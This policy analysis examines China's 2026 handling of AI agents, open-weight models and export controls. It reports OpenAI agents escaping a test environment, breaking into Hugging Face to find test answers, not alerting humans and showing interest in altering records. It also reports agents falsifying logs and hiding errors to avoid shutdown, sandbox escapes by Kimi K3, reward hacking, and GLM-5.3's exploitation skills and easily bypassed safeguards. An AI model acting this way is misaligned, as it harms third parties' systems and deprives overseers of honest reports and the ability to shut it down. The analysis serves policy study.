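On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and data. Legal Daily's *OpenAI模型失控敲响网络安全警钟* (2026) dates the break-in to 11 July. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack, and they searched Hugging Face's servers for the test answers without being told to. METR and Redwood Research, two American safety research groups, later investigated. According to ChinaTalk's summary of their findings, none of the agents alerted a human, and at least a fifth showed interest in altering the records of what they had done.

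This is much closer to what Yao and Zeng warn about than anything OpenClaw did. Experts told Legal Daily that no country had rules to stop agents from escaping and attacking other systems on their own, and that legislation was urgently needed.

The MSS published its own article on the incident on 5 August. It warned that AI might break through the limits people set, and that the consequences would be unthinkable if this spread to government, finance or energy. The ministry blamed closed models in particular, arguing that their users might get no warning when a model goes out of control, be unable to stop it and never find out what happened. It also pointed out that the investigators had ended up using a Chinese open-source model.

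That argument doesn't fit the incident well. OpenAI built the models and had full access to them, and the agents still got out. According to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, researchers reported in August that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had also got around a test environment and reached information outside it. The MSS gave decent privacy advice, but following it would not have helped Hugging Face. The ministry advised ordinary people to avoid foreign AI tools of unknown origin, not to share their bank card numbers and to give AI as few permissions as possible.

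Other official reactions were more technical. Science and Technology Daily, MOST's newspaper, reported the findings soberly and said safety research could no longer avoid the question of detecting such behaviour. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at CCID, an industry ministry institute, recommended treating every agent as a potential insider threat, with restricted permissions and automatic circuit breakers. Neither proposed a new law. ChinaTalk concluded that Beijing understood the danger but did not yet see it as urgent.

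The CAC responded on 1 September with Wang Lihong's warning about frontier models that attack real systems. According to Outlook India's account, Wang's description matches the July incident in almost every detail. The CAC issued no new rule with the warning. The planned standard would not help much if 人民邮电报 described it correctly, because it covers agents offered to the public. OpenAI's agents were in an internal test, and one of the models behind them had not been released. A Chinese laboratory could repeat that test without the standard applying to it.

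### What companies have to do so far

| Date in 2026 | Document | Issued by | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Implementation opinions on agents | CAC, NDRC, MIIT | Policy guidance |
| 27 June | Plan for basic security requirements for agent applications | National standards administration | Mandatory once finished |
| 1 July | Guidelines on deploying and using agents | TC260 | Guidance |
| 29 July | Draft guide on how agents interact with each other and with tools | TC260 | Draft guidance |
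| 14 September | Framework 3.0, with an appendix on agents | TC260 | Guidance |
| 4 November | Self-discipline pact on agents | CAICT, Huawei, Tencent and others | Voluntary |
| Early November | Notice on devices with built-in agents | MIIT | Duties tied to device testing and upgrades |

The July entries come from Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* and its record of the consultation, which closed on 12 August. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) treats the draft guide and the mandatory standard as parts of one effort to extend regulation from AI's output to its actions.

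MIIT's notice sets the firmest requirements so far. It applies to phones, tablets, wearables and similar devices that come with an agent installed. According to 天极网, a technology news site, these must pass checks on how the agent works with the device before they can connect to China's networks, and companies must have the agent's fraud risks assessed. To upgrade the agent on devices already in use, a company must send MIIT a plan covering the timing, the number and type of users, and data security. It must then report back, and experts evaluate the upgrade before the company can officially offer the service.

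This is a real check before full release, which is what Yao and the other IDAIS signatories want for the most powerful models. But the notice covers products according to the device they run on, so an agent running in a data centre doesn't need the check even if it is far more capable than a phone assistant that does. MIIT probably chose phones because it already approves telecoms equipment and so didn't need new legal powers.

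The notice also gives phone makers that want their devices approved a good reason to follow national standards issued as guidance. Built-in agents are supposed to carry a unique identity code based on a new series of these standards. Ma's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* reports that the Electronics Standardization Institute drafted the eight documents in the series with more than 30 organisations, including Huawei and Tsinghua.

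The companies' own pact covers more of the danger but has no penalties. Its 20 founders promise risk assessment, monitoring and circuit breakers in case agents exceed their permissions or get out of control, according to 联合早报's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026). They also promise users final control over "important matters", which leaves the companies room to decide what is important. The May policy, by contrast, gives users the final say over everything an agent decides by itself.

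### The four questions

1. Did the wording come from the scientists? Very little of it can be traced to them. In a lecture in December 2025, Zhang Ya-Qin predicted an "internet of agents" and warned that agents would cause unpredictable chains of failures. The May policy plans an "intelligent internet" with a registry of agents, and mentions systemic risks. Engineers across the industry were discussing the same things, though, and the lecture wasn't published until March. The legal scholars behind the CASS model law had a more demanding proposal that spring. They wanted developers to guard against catastrophes caused by loss of control, and wanted this duty to cover agents. The policy contains nothing of the kind.

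2. Was there a channel to the decision? Yes, and it ran mainly through technical staff. Agent safety is one of the priorities of TC260's working group on AI safety, which Zhou Bowen chairs and which has admitted Concordia AI as a member. China Mobile's researchers also know the problem first-hand. With colleagues at a Beijing university, they gave ten leading models tasks that an agent could complete only by doing something malicious, and eight of the models misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Some agents that expected to be shut down falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. If those researchers have a say in the mandatory standard, it could include a test for such behaviour without any famous scientist asking for one.

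3. Which body gained, and which resisted? All three signatories got something. The CAC signed first and leads the mandatory standard. The NDRC got a policy that promotes agents across the economy, and MIIT got work on technology and standards, and later issued its own rules for devices. No agency is known to have objected. That counts against The Economist's picture of ministries deadlocked over safety and speed, but only a little, because it is easy to agree on a text that obliges nobody to do much. The harder test will come when the CAC's standard is ready, since a phone assistant could then fall under both the CAC's requirements and MIIT's.

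4. What other cause could explain the result? Ordinary cybersecurity explains most of it. A commentary on 环球网, a Chinese news site, gave OpenClaw as one reason for the May policy, because people could induce such agents to launch cyberattacks. The government also needed people to trust agents if it was going to reach its adoption target, and it had begun to treat them as a strategic industry. Two weeks before the policy, it blocked a foreign takeover of the Chinese agent company Manus, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The Hugging Face incident can't have caused either the policy or the order for a mandatory standard, because both came first. The scientists' older warnings may have mattered in a less direct way. By 2026 "loss of control" was already an official category of risk, thanks partly to the Framework, so officials had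 a name ready for what agents were starting to do.

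## Open-weight models: release, export control and company practice

A company that runs an AI agent on its own servers can switch the agent off. It gives up that control when it publishes the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, because anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, and China's leaders encourage this. The scientists' warnings therefore conflict with something the party wants, whereas the Framework and CnAISDA require it to give up very little.

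*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report that argues for releasing models in stages, treats open weights as a special case because users can fine-tune a model (train it further) to get round its safeguards, and nobody can contain it once it is released. The circuit breakers that TC260 recommends don't help much, because they work only if whoever runs the model wants them to. Gao Wen's point about testing is also more serious for open weights. If a capable model can pass its tests and misbehave later, its makers need a way to withdraw it, and they can't withdraw weights that others have already downloaded.

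### The arguments over openness

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Xi told WAIC to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). The slogan he used, "open source and openness" (开源开放), dates back to the 2017 national AI plan. *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from the Australian think tank ASPI, interprets it as referring to sharing in a broad sense, not specifically to AI models. Even so, two days after Xi spoke, Alibaba announced that its Qwen-3.8 model would be open, although the previous version had been closed.

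Chinese companies have their own reasons to publish model weights. A start-up short of chips struggles to serve users while training its next model, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*. Publishing the weights lets other people run the model on their own hardware, and the start-up still gets attention from investors and recruits. Open models also benefit the state by spreading Chinese technical standards in developing countries and helping domestic chipmakers, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. The strategy has worked well so far. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, Just Security reports.

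Z.ai, the Beijing company known in China as Zhipu, has made the clearest case that openness can also improve safety. It wrote that a world with open attack surfaces "must also have an open shield". Its best example is the July break-in at Hugging Face, which the victims investigated with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after safeguards on leading American models blocked their requests. Open models do help defenders who lack access to the best closed ones, but attackers can download them too.

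Chinese officials and companies have acknowledged the risks too. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that version 2.0 of the Framework discussed the dangers of open-source models in more depth than the first. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist (not to be confused with Andrew Yao), said in November 2026 that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm.

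The scientists who warn about extinction have mostly called for testing before release, not for closed models. The London declaration that Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed in April 2026 asked for a legal agreement on such tests, with delays where necessary. This request is more demanding for open-weight models, because a company that finds a flaw after publishing the weights can no longer restrict access, as it could with a closed model. Lawyers writing in *Science* in 2025 praised China's exemptions for open-source models but asked for more caution with frontier models. These two positions conflict for the best Chinese models, which by 2026 were both open-source and frontier models.

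### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai's chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines, including the one on cyberattacks, in 2024.

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software vulnerabilities, by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company did not expect the model to also become so much better at exploiting them, and its model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on hardened software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and its predecessor 24.4%. On a larger set of 869 exploitation tasks, it completed 130 within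 six hours, compared with 39 for the older model. Both models have the same base, so all of the improvement came from the later stages of training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the best American models well ahead on ExploitBench, at 76% to 78%.

Z.ai and partners it chose did the testing. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several security companies, including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, as partners in the trials. They found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. The named partners include no government tester and neither of the institutions that do most of China's public safety testing, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The two-week delay applied only to the weights. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*,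 customers could already use the model through Z.ai's subscriptions and paid API.

Z.ai released the weights on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. It had published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the main model's release was still pending. The main model's licence lets users run it locally, fine-tune it and sell services based on it. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a security review is compulsory only for organisations with annual turnover above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. This requirement covers a few giant cloud companies, which are probably the users least likely to use the model to attack a power grid. Axios reported that Z.ai admitted it could not control how people changed or used the model after release.

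The delay did have some value, because Z.ai alerted organisations to the flaws it had found, and attackers could no longer use the ones they fixed in time. But two weeks is a short time to repair hundreds of projects. In April, Anthropic had given only trusted defenders access to its first model with similar abilities. The delay seems to have done less for the model's own safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques usually got round them. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in that result. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards also let it help develop exploits.

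Z.ai's model card gives results on 16 benchmarks, none of which measures safety, so outsiders can't tell what the company learned from its own evaluation. They also can't tell what result would have led it to withhold the weights. It evidently expected to release them, since it announced the length of the delay in advance.

### Kimi and other models

By November, other Chinese companies were taking different precautions. Ding and Anderson describe most of them in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

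| Company and model | Precaution | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Delayed the weights for testing and warnings to software makers | Attackers eventually get the full ability |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Reduced offensive cyber abilities | Fine-tuning may restore some of them |
| Tencent, Hy4 | Reduced cyber functions | The same |
| Alibaba, latest Qwen flagship | Did not publish the weights | Outside researchers can't examine or adapt the full model |

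For an open model, Moonshot's method is better in principle than training the model to refuse, because a user who removes a refusal gets the ability behind it but can unlock much less in a model that never learned the attack. Moonshot and Tencent also tried to improve their models' defensive skills, which is difficult because finding a flaw to repair it is nearly the same task as finding one to exploit it. It is not publicly known how much offensive ability Kimi lost.

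Kimi K3, the July model, may have been less dangerous than its reputation suggested. In joint tests by the American and British AI institutes, it didn't achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious kind of success, on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. But GLM-5.3 came out a month later and scored far higher than Kimi K3 in Z.ai's own ExploitBench tests, so one open Chinese model's result gives little reassurance about the next model.

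Ding and Anderson present the companies' restraint as following a government proposal in October to ban exports of AI that can attack critical systems. The proposal probably had an effect, especially on companies that want foreign customers, but it can't explain the delay to GLM-5.3 two months earlier. On 29 October, less than two weeks after the proposal, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported limits on Kimi's offensive abilities, so Moonshot may have decided on them before it saw the text.

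### The October export controls

Officials had been discussing such restrictions with companies since June. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) led the talks and the state planning agency took part, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, wrote that the ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and that the options went as far as barring the public release of the companies' most advanced models.

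The published proposal was much milder. On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM and MOST issued Announcement 48, which would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. It would ban the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the public could comment until 15 November.

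One requirement took effect at once. Until the new catalogue is in force, companies have to register exports of any of the 40 technologies with MOFCOM beforehand. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for this in earlier revisions, and suggests that the government wants better data before it decides what to license. Although registration isn't a licence, it is one of the few binding duties in China that apply to a frontier model's weights.

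The AI bans cover:

- tools that generate malicious code and evade detection, if they can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems
- high-performance agents for use in those same systems
- models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law
- very accurate systems for detecting fakes in China's cross-border data

Colville adds in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the first ban covers high success rates at escaping sandboxes and self-replication. No other proposed binding rule in China has come closer to the Beijing red lines, two of which concern cyberattacks and AI copying itself.

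A frontier model would need an export licence if it had at least two trillion parameters, used at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training, or ranked in the top ten of certain leaderboards. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the first limit. GLM-5.3 has only 753 billion, but its scores might put it in a top ten. The leaderboard test is an odd measure of danger because it is relative. A model ranked eleventh in 2028 could be much better at hacking than the top model of 2026.

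How a model leaves China matters as much as what it can do:

| Route abroad | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use the model through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| The technology is already public | Outside the controls |
| A company exports open-source AI technology | Simplified procedures, such as automatic licensing |
| A Chinese provider runs the model on its own servers abroad | May qualify for automatic licensing |
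| A company transfers a covered model's weights to a foreign firm | Normal licence |

The first row comes from Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026), and most of the others come from The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

MOFCOM says the proposal is meant to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Its treatment of open-source technology doesn't fit that purpose well. An attacker abroad would most want downloadable weights, and the proposal makes those easier to export than technology shared under a private contract with a foreign company, which could at least identify its users. An export rule also does nothing about a dangerous model inside China.

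The list makes more sense as protection of know-how, since it includes chip designs, computing clusters and methods of speeding up training. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains in its guide *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that the controls would cover finished weights, source code and key checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). A model trained on sensitive Chinese data could need a licence even if the data never left the country. In the July talks, officials had also considered making it an offence under the National Security Law to steal or leak AI technology, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026).

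The controls mainly cover know-how, with a few bans aimed at serious misuse. A banned technology can't get a licence, even an automatic one, so a future open model that crossed the cyber thresholds might be illegal to publish worldwide. The final text would have to settle whether publishing such a model counts as exporting the banned technology. GLM-5.3's weights were already public seven weeks before the announcement, so it probably falls under the exemption for public technology.

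The columnist Catherine Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of open models but is making clear that it can. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium thinks a major security incident could change the government's mind about open weights, according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Weights already released would still be in circulation if that happened.

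### What the safety measurements show

The most regular Chinese measurements come from Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Its first report covered the third quarter of 2025 and included models from 15 leading Chinese and foreign developers. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* lists four kinds of risk that the platform tracks: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The platform is meant to apply the same tests to every company over time, since developers' own safety reports use different methods and nobody else verifies them.

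In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This is roughly what one would expect given companies' incentives. A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent causes an immediate scandal, and developers can train it to refuse. Training a model not to deceive its testers is harder, and no Chinese rule requires it.

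Concordia AI launched the second version of the platform at WAIC on 19 July and reported in August that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. If the tests also changed in the new version, that may account for part of the increase. But the increase is consistent with what Z.ai said about its own model that same month, and such an index can rise because models become more capable, even when their safeguards stay the same.

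CAICT's tests of open-source coding models in November 2025 were narrower, but they came from an institute under a ministry. According to Concordia AI's summary, most of the models lacked adequate safeguards against cyber misuse. Ding and Anderson, citing the security company CrowdStrike, report that hackers have since used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. ASPI reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found users could get round DeepSeek's cyber safeguards just by asking again.

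### Promises and practice

The safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 are voluntary, as are the later ones on agents. Few companies have published documents that would let outsiders check whether they are keeping these commitments.

In a safety framework, a company says in advance which test results would make it add protections or stop. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists a framework for each of five American companies and none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) named the same five as having published fuller frameworks, but found faults in these too, including missing numerical thresholds and a lack of independent audits. A Chinese company may test more than it publishes, but its customers then have to trust its account of that testing.

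The framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in 2025 calls for suspending a model's development or release if the model crosses a red line. A model that has crossed only an early-warning line is in a "yellow zone" and should get stronger protections and controlled deployment. None of the leading models the two organisations tested had crossed a red line.

The yellow zone is hard to apply to open-weight models, because nobody can control the deployment of a model that anyone can download. Taken literally, the framework would bar developers from publishing a yellow model's weights, or at least require them to remove the dangerous ability first, as Moonshot tried to do. The framework doesn't bind other companies. Z.ai's two-week delay isn't a substitute for controlled deployment.

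ByteDance's new safety department is probably a smaller change than its name suggests. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) reported in August that it ranks alongside Seed, the unit that develops ByteDance's models, and that a former TikTok executive, Wang Yinglei, leads it. However, the department grew out of a data team, and TechNode lists its tasks as finding, generating, cleaning and evaluating training data. Data work can make a model safer, for instance by removing instructions for making weapons, but none of the listed tasks involves deciding whether a model is safe to release.

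DeepSeek has worked on reward hacking, a problem closer to the scientists' concerns, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task properly. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they searched Hugging Face's servers for test answers. Concordia AI's October newsletter described how DeepSeek tries to reduce reward hacking by agents, and Z.ai also studied the problem while training GLM-5.3. Companies have a commercial reason to do this research, since customers don't want to pay for a coding agent that fakes its results. They are therefore more likely to continue it than work that only a regulator or a worried scientist would ask for, but they could stop once their agents were reliable enough to sell.

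### The four questions

1. Did the proposal come from the scientists? Z.ai's delay resembles the testing and delays that the London signatories had asked for four months earlier, and the link through its chief executive makes some influence plausible. Anthropic's restricted release was a closer and more famous precedent, though, and Z.ai explained the delay by the model's abilities. The proposed bans on exporting AI that escapes sandboxes or copies itself have a stronger connection to the scientists, since self-replication had been in both the Beijing red lines and the Framework since 2024. But MOFCOM could have taken it straight from the Framework.

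2. Was there a channel to the decision? The companies had the better one. MOFCOM consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai directly, and a group of legal scholars offered a proposal. MOST, which co-issued the announcement, is the ministry to which Xue Lan's expert committee belongs, but there is no public sign that the committee took part. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, the discussion turns to why AI companies may have more influence over government policy now than they ever will again.

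3. Which body gained, and which resisted? MOFCOM gained a register of AI exports and possibly the power to license them. The CAC, which has most of the practical experience of testing models before release, isn't a signatory. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that companies spend the overwhelming majority of their time on those tests on content, but that the CAC's system could handle cyber risks fairly smoothly. Compliance Week argues that this would take new standards and no new legal theory. No agency is known to have opposed the controls. The special treatment for open-source technology suggests that someone argued successfully against the harsher options from July, and both the companies and Xi's support for openness pointed that way.

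4. What other cause could explain the result? For the export controls, protecting technology that China had only recently caught up in would be enough, particularly after Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June. For the companies, the fear of helping a spectacular cyberattack is sufficient, and Alibaba may also have kept its weights because it can charge for access. The scientists' warnings aren't necessary to explain any of these decisions. They are most useful for explaining why a trade ministry's list of valuable technologies also includes machines that copy themselves.

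## Security officials and the refusal to slow down

The Economist's claim that most Chinese security officials fear falling behind America more than they fear AI is hard to check, because few of these officials explain their views in public. One of the most important, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin, did so in September 2026, when he published a long article on the dangers of AI. In the same few days, Chinese officials and state media dismissed an American proposal to slow the technology down. The magazine seems to have been roughly right that these officials don't put runaway AI first, but it left out the danger Chen wrote about most, which is foreigners using AI against China.

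### The minister's six risks

Chen's article appeared on 13 September in 中国网信, a government magazine on internet policy. The published summary lists six risks, in this order:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict.
2. AI finds and exploits software flaws on an industrial scale, which endangers China's critical infrastructure. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
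3. Foreign spies collect data with AI, while careless Chinese users hand sensitive information to foreign products.
4. "Certain countries" use blacklists, technology controls and closed systems to keep others from advancing.
5. Opaque algorithms and automated decisions undermine public order, and the law can't keep up.
6. AI changes warfare, as it did in the American and Israeli conflict with Iran.

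AI escaping human control isn't on the list. Chen came closest when discussing "lobster" agents such as OpenClaw, but the danger described was outsiders taking over the agent. Yet five weeks earlier, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the ministry had warned that AI might break through the limits people set.

World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper that relayed a New York Times report, called the article Beijing's highest-level and most detailed statement so far on AI's security risks. It may be the most detailed, but Xi, who outranks Chen, had spoken in Shanghai in July about preventing loss of control.

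Chen's article partly supports The Economist's account. In David Cowhig's English translation (2026), Chen calls AI a new arena for rivalry between major powers, with innovation as the main driving force and security as the baseline. His remedies, as 联合早报 summarised them, include more research on chips and other core technologies. Both points are consistent with a worry about falling behind. But Chen also wanted better laws, earlier warning of risks and a platform for supervising AI security, so he was asking for both speed and regulation.

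The Economist compared a fear of falling behind with a fear of AI. Most of Chen's article is about a third fear, that of an enemy who has AI. This fear is a reason to catch up with America, but it can also be a reason to regulate at home, because criminals could use a Chinese open-weight model to attack the same infrastructure that Chen wants to protect from Mythos. Z.ai had released a model with strong hacking abilities two weeks before the article came out.

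One minister's views also can't establish what "most" security officials think. In May 2026 Matt Sheehan said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that he had heard conflicting accounts of how officials reacted to Mythos. Some reportedly treated it as another cyber problem like those they had handled for years, while others seemed badly shaken.

### What security think tanks add

Researchers close to the security authorities have gone further than the minister. In autumn 2025 Li Yan, who directs the technology and cyber security institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), named two global dangers. One was loss of control, which the think tank's December 2024 essay had not explicitly discussed. The other was that great powers might misjudge each other and slide into a confrontation they couldn't stop. According to AI Safety in China's summary,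 most of Li's other points were criticisms of the United States, whose policy she compared to its earlier containment of the Soviet Union and Japan.

According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a CICIR essay of 13 May 2026 warned more specifically that losing control of AI could set off nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. The essay also argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards a way of governing AI.

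So people in security circles can resent American policy and still worry about AI itself. The essays are weaker evidence about the officials those researchers advise. The May essay came out on the day Trump's visit to Beijing began, when it was useful to mention a shared danger.

### Amodei's proposal

In June and July 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said that safety might require deliberately slower development. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) reports that mainstream Chinese media gave these statements some coverage and that the government did not respond.

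It responded within days to "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September. Amodei's plan is roughly that companies in democracies would slow the development of new models, but by no more than their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. To make room for a slowdown, the United States would widen that lead with tighter chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Eventually the slowdown would become worldwide, with China's cooperation.

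Amodei was in effect proposing that China cooperate after the United States had held it back. The essay also does not say how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that he asked people in Washington who wanted stricter controls first, and got no clear answer. If no lead ever feels safe, the controls stay and the slowdown never starts. Chinese officials had good reason to suspect this would happen.

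### The official replies

On 13 September, Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, called the essay a Cold War script. It accepted that there was a risk of losing control of AI but argued that excluding China would increase that risk.

The next day China Daily called the appeals by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. According to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, it added that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry said the same day that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance.

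Two days later, Global Times quoted Chinese experts on the American debate over slowing AI, in which the speaker of the House of Representatives had ruled out a moratorium. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports their view that both sides wanted to contain China. It is hard to see what American proposal these experts would have welcomed if they regarded both slowing down and refusing to slow down as containment.

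Sheehan and Zhuang point out that the official attacks were overwhelmingly about how Amodei and others talk about China, and hardly about pacing. Amodei had combined a technology proposal with an attack on the Communist Party, and the party responded mainly to the attack.

Guo's second statement, on 15 September, suggests they are right. Asked about American researchers who feared extinction, he said that because AI was developing at "an incredible speed", it was all the more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards", according to Rediff. His answer closely follows a sentence from Xi's Shanghai speech, as Xinhua quoted it in Chinese in July, and includes the link between speed and safeguards that the official English version left out. The foreign ministry had dismissed the proposal a day earlier, but now repeated one of its premises, that faster AI requires faster work on safety, without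 saying that AI should slow down.

The state broadcaster's commentary channel, Yuyuan Tantian, attacked Anthropic on 30 August, almost two weeks before the essay came out, so the attack was not a reply to it. The channel argued that Anthropic sincerely believes its own safety standards are the world's, and called this outlook an "American disease". It also asked for "a scientific definition that both sides can accept" of what counts as a safety threat. ChinaTalk took this to mean that Beijing won't accept a definition of AI safety borrowed wholly from the West. Chinese and foreign scientists had already tried to produce a shared definition in the IDAIS red lines.

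### Companies, advisers and the silent scientists

The most openly accelerationist remark came from a businessman, Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks that worried Americans. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. Catherine Thorbecke quotes the remark and rejects its conclusion in her Korea Times column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

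Thorbecke is right to reject the argument for speeding up to discover dangers, because a company that does so will find a danger when it is harder to stop. Chinese developers also had some evidence at home, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 had already got around a test environment in August. Huawei makes AI chips, so it would profit if everyone went faster.

Xu's premise, that China is too far behind to worry, is more widely shared. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, writes that Chinese companies are working on recursive self-improvement but expect takeoff to be a long way off because they are short of computing power. Policymakers seem to agree, and worry more about deepfakes of leaders, children's safety and unrest. For someone who believes this, a slowdown means accepting immediate drawbacks for a remote benefit.

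This account has two problems. The CAC's standards committee released Framework 3.0 on 14 September, the day of Guo's first reply, and the framework's preface treats self-improvement as a trend that has already begun. Some companies may also take the subject more seriously than they appear to. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, whom Thompson (2026) interviewed for *How China Thinks About AI*, notes that DeepSeek and Moonshot both describe AGI as their goal. He thinks Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers that can borrow whatever American companies learn about alignment and security. Such a laboratory could believe in the risk and still see no reason to slow down, because it expects others to solve the problem.

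Sheehan and Zhuang found more scepticism than rejection below the official level. Some Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that the plan could work. Some influential members of China's AI policy community said in conversation that they were increasingly concerned about the most advanced models and interested in pacing as one possible response.

None of the five scientists best known for warning about AI appears to have answered Amodei in public. Their earlier positions suggest some sympathy. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had signed the London declaration in April, which called for delaying releases where necessary, and Zeng Yi had written sympathetically about a ban on superintelligence. But Amodei's essay recommends stricter chip controls on China, which made it hard for the Chinese scientists most likely to agree with him to say so, especially once the foreign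 ministry had condemned the essay. Their silence is therefore poor evidence of what they think of pacing.

China does sometimes delay AI. In 2023, companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules. The government was making sure it could control what chatbots told people. Concern that a model might be impossible to control has not yet led it to impose a similar delay.

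### When Beijing tightens its grip

Singer and Sheehan have a more general theory of when China restrains AI. In their account, the leadership loosens control when it feels technologically weak, so that the industry can grow, and tightens it when it feels strong. The state of the economy also affects how much regulation the leadership is willing to impose.

| Period | View of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
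|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | Steady growth of about 6.5% | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Confident | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, first binding AI rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Shocked by ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, property crisis | Softer chatbot rules, more power for the NDRC |
| Since early 2025 | Confident after DeepSeek | Still weak | Uncertain |

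They say confidence and growth had moved together until 2025. The two middle periods fit this pattern well, but the first fits less well because the economy was growing steadily while Chinese AI was behind. With only four periods to compare, that exception weakens the claim.

The theory explains the softening of the chatbot rules in 2023 very well, but it explains AI safety policy less well. The party called for oversight of AI safety in July 2024, and TC260 wrote its first passage on AI escaping control that September, both when the theory predicts that the leadership would be loosening. The State Council then dropped the AI law in May 2025, when confidence had returned. The order for a mandatory agent standard in June 2026 fits the theory better, but only if Beijing still felt strong after Mythos, which is far from certain.

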